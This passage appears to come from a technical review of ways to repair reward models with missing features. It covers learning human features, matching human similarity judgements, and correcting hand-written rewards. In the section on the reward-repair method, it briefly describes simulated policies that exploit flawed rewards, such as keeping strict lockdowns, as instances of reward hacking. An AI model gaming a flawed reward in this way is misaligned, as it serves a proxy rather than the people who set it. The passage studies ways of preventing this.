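Once a developer knows that features are missing, one repair is to learn them from people directly. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, review over 100 robotics papers and argue that robots should learn which aspects of a task people consider before learning how people weigh them. They define a good set of robot features φ as one from which a linear map F can recover the person's own features φ_H. Their score for φ is

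−(smallest total of ‖Fᵀφ − φ_H‖² over all situations) − λ·(number of features in φ).

The last term discourages irrelevant features, which a learner could mistake for relevant ones.

This definition is closely related to linear realizability. Suppose a person's reward is w·φ_H, and the recovered features are never further than e from the true ones. Then the head θ = Fw predicts the reward to within

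|w·φ_H − θ·φ| = |w·(φ_H − Fᵀφ)| ≤ ‖w‖·e.

So the approximation error ε from the regret bound is at most ‖w‖·e. If w has length 2 and e is 0.05, ε is at most 0.1. A developer who can bound e restores the guarantee, apart from that error. But ε is a worst-case error, while the score adds up squared errors, so the score can be good even if the recovery is poor in a few situations.

The derivation also assumes that the reward is linear in the person's own features. In the candour example, people might name "the user asked" and "the response is candid" as the features they care about. Even if a network recovered both perfectly, the linear head would still fail because nobody named the match between them as a feature.

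Teaching a model better features takes human effort. In the simplest version, people label many situations with the values of each feature, and a model learns to predict these labels. For a chatbot, they might rate responses separately for tact, accuracy and fit with the request. Bobu and colleagues conclude from their review that more structured features give better alignment and performance, but always require more work from people.

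### Do human-like similarities help?

People may find it easier to say how similar two actions are than to list what matters about them. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether features that reproduce such judgements make values easier to learn. People rated 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, on ten scales including morality, fairness and honesty. Other participants rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs, and the researchers obtained similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models.

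Each learner predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using fixed similarities from one model. If the similarities are inner products of feature vectors, this is equivalent to fitting a linear head. The learner chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, receiving a noisy version of the human rating each time. It then chose among the other 25 with no further feedback.

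Models whose similarities were closer to people's led to better choices among the new actions. The rank correlation between this closeness and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity and 0.35 for fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, for which the correlation was −0.24 and not statistically significant. The correlation was strongest for similarities between old and new actions (0.77 for morality, compared with 0.50 for similarities among old actions), as one would expect if these determine how the learner generalises.

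The reported significance levels overstate the evidence. Some correlations as low as 0.13 have p-values below 0.0001. With only 20 models, that is possible only if repeated runs with the same model count as independent. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it changed the similarities directly. Moving each model's similarities towards the human ones improved its results in every case.

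Wynn and colleagues also let nine chat models choose actions themselves, with earlier ratings in the prompt. The correlation fell to 0.1, partly because most of these models almost never chose a bad action, which left little room for improvement. Collecting similarity ratings also takes a lot of work. The 50 actions took about 28,000 individual judgements, and 1,000 actions would form almost 500,000 pairs.

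More human-like features aren't always better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) treats learning from a person as communication over a noisy channel. The person answers questions such as "is this object closer to the first or the second?", and the model interprets the answers using its own measure of similarity. If the person and the model disagree on a share p of these questions, each answer carries 1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits of information.

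| Disagreement p | Bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |

The theory predicts a U-shape, in which models learn from few examples most easily when their alignment is very high or very low. A comparison of 491 image models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people showed that shape. Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in accuracy when models learned each new category from a single example.

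A similar pattern appeared on photographs chosen because they fool most image models. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models classified 59.9% correctly, the five least aligned 30.9%, and the five nearest the average only 10.3%. These groups are small, and their models may differ in general quality. Adjusted for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between accuracy on these photographs and squared distance from average alignment was only 0.15 to 0.24.

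The theory may not explain the left side of the U. It requires a model that reverses most human judgements and a learner that flips them back, which seems unlikely for a working image classifier. The low-alignment models may instead have good features that differ from people's. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

This is an objection to human-like similarity as a general repair, since similar outputs don't require similar representations. Suppose a reward depends equally on two features and we multiply the first by 10. A head that divides the first weight by 10 gives every response the same score as before, so linear realizability is unaffected. But the similarities now depend almost entirely on the first feature. This can mislead a learner with few labels, because a penalty on the size of the weights makes it rely on large features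 first. Human-like similarities may therefore reduce the number of labels a head needs, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear head to express the reward. Sucholutsky and Griffiths likewise conclude that high alignment with human representations is often sufficient for good performance with limited data, but not necessary.

### Correcting a flawed reward

A developer can also keep the flawed reward and learn what to add to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for hand-written rewards, using a method that repeats four steps.

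1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Fit a correction g to all the preferences so far, so that the original reward plus g predicts them.
4. Use the corrected reward in the next round.

Many corrections to a reward can fit the same preferences. If the original reward scores the worse behaviour 3 and the better one 1, the correction could raise the better score or lower the worse one. The method favours lowering the worse score by penalising increases, because hand-written rewards often score some behaviours too highly. It also penalises changes to behaviours that the original reward already ranks correctly. Both penalties fade over time in case these assumptions are wrong.

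The researchers tested the method in four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. In the pandemic task, the original reward left out the political damage lockdowns cause, so a policy trained on it kept strict rules even when infections were low. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed far fewer preferences. Fitting the correction with the ordinary preference loss gave worse and less stable results.

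A computer generated all the preferences from the true reward, and each result averages only three runs. Further training on the repaired reward was harmless in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated, so the repaired reward was accurate enough for the optimisation used during the repair but not for much more optimisation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows only roughly as √T. But the proof assumes that the total reward of a behaviour is linear in known features, which a developer with inadequate features can't assume. The proof is also for a variant of the method that sometimes compares other pairs of policies to reduce uncertainty, a step they left out of their experiments. They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This result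 doesn't need linear features, but it requires preferences without noise, and the simulated preferences were noisy.

The correction was a neural network that took the full state of each simulation as input, including what the original reward had left out. For a language model with frozen features, a linear correction w·φ would add nothing, because θ·φ + w·φ is another linear head. The correction has to be non-linear, like the product of the two features in the candour example, or use additional features.

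### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Main cost | What it assumes | Does it restore a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn people's features first | Labels for every feature | People can name what matters, and reward is linear in it | Yes, up to the worst recovery error |
| Match human similarities | Ratings of very many pairs | Similarity judgements reflect the relevant values | No, though results improved in small tests |
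| Learn a correction | Preferences and a newly trained policy in each round | The correction can read what the original reward missed | Only under linear features or noise-free preferences |

Reading another layer or unfreezing the network is worth trying before any of these because it needs no new human labels, although neither option comes with a guarantee.

If the residuals point to a specific group of prompts, a learned correction probably takes the least work of the three, since it needs only comparisons that expose the fault, but none of the experiments tested it on a language model's reward head. Learning people's features is the only repair that directly reduces ε, but it helps only with features that someone has thought to name. For other features, the developer depends on the detection tests, which find a missing feature only after its absence has caused errors on prompts that someone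 labelled correctly.
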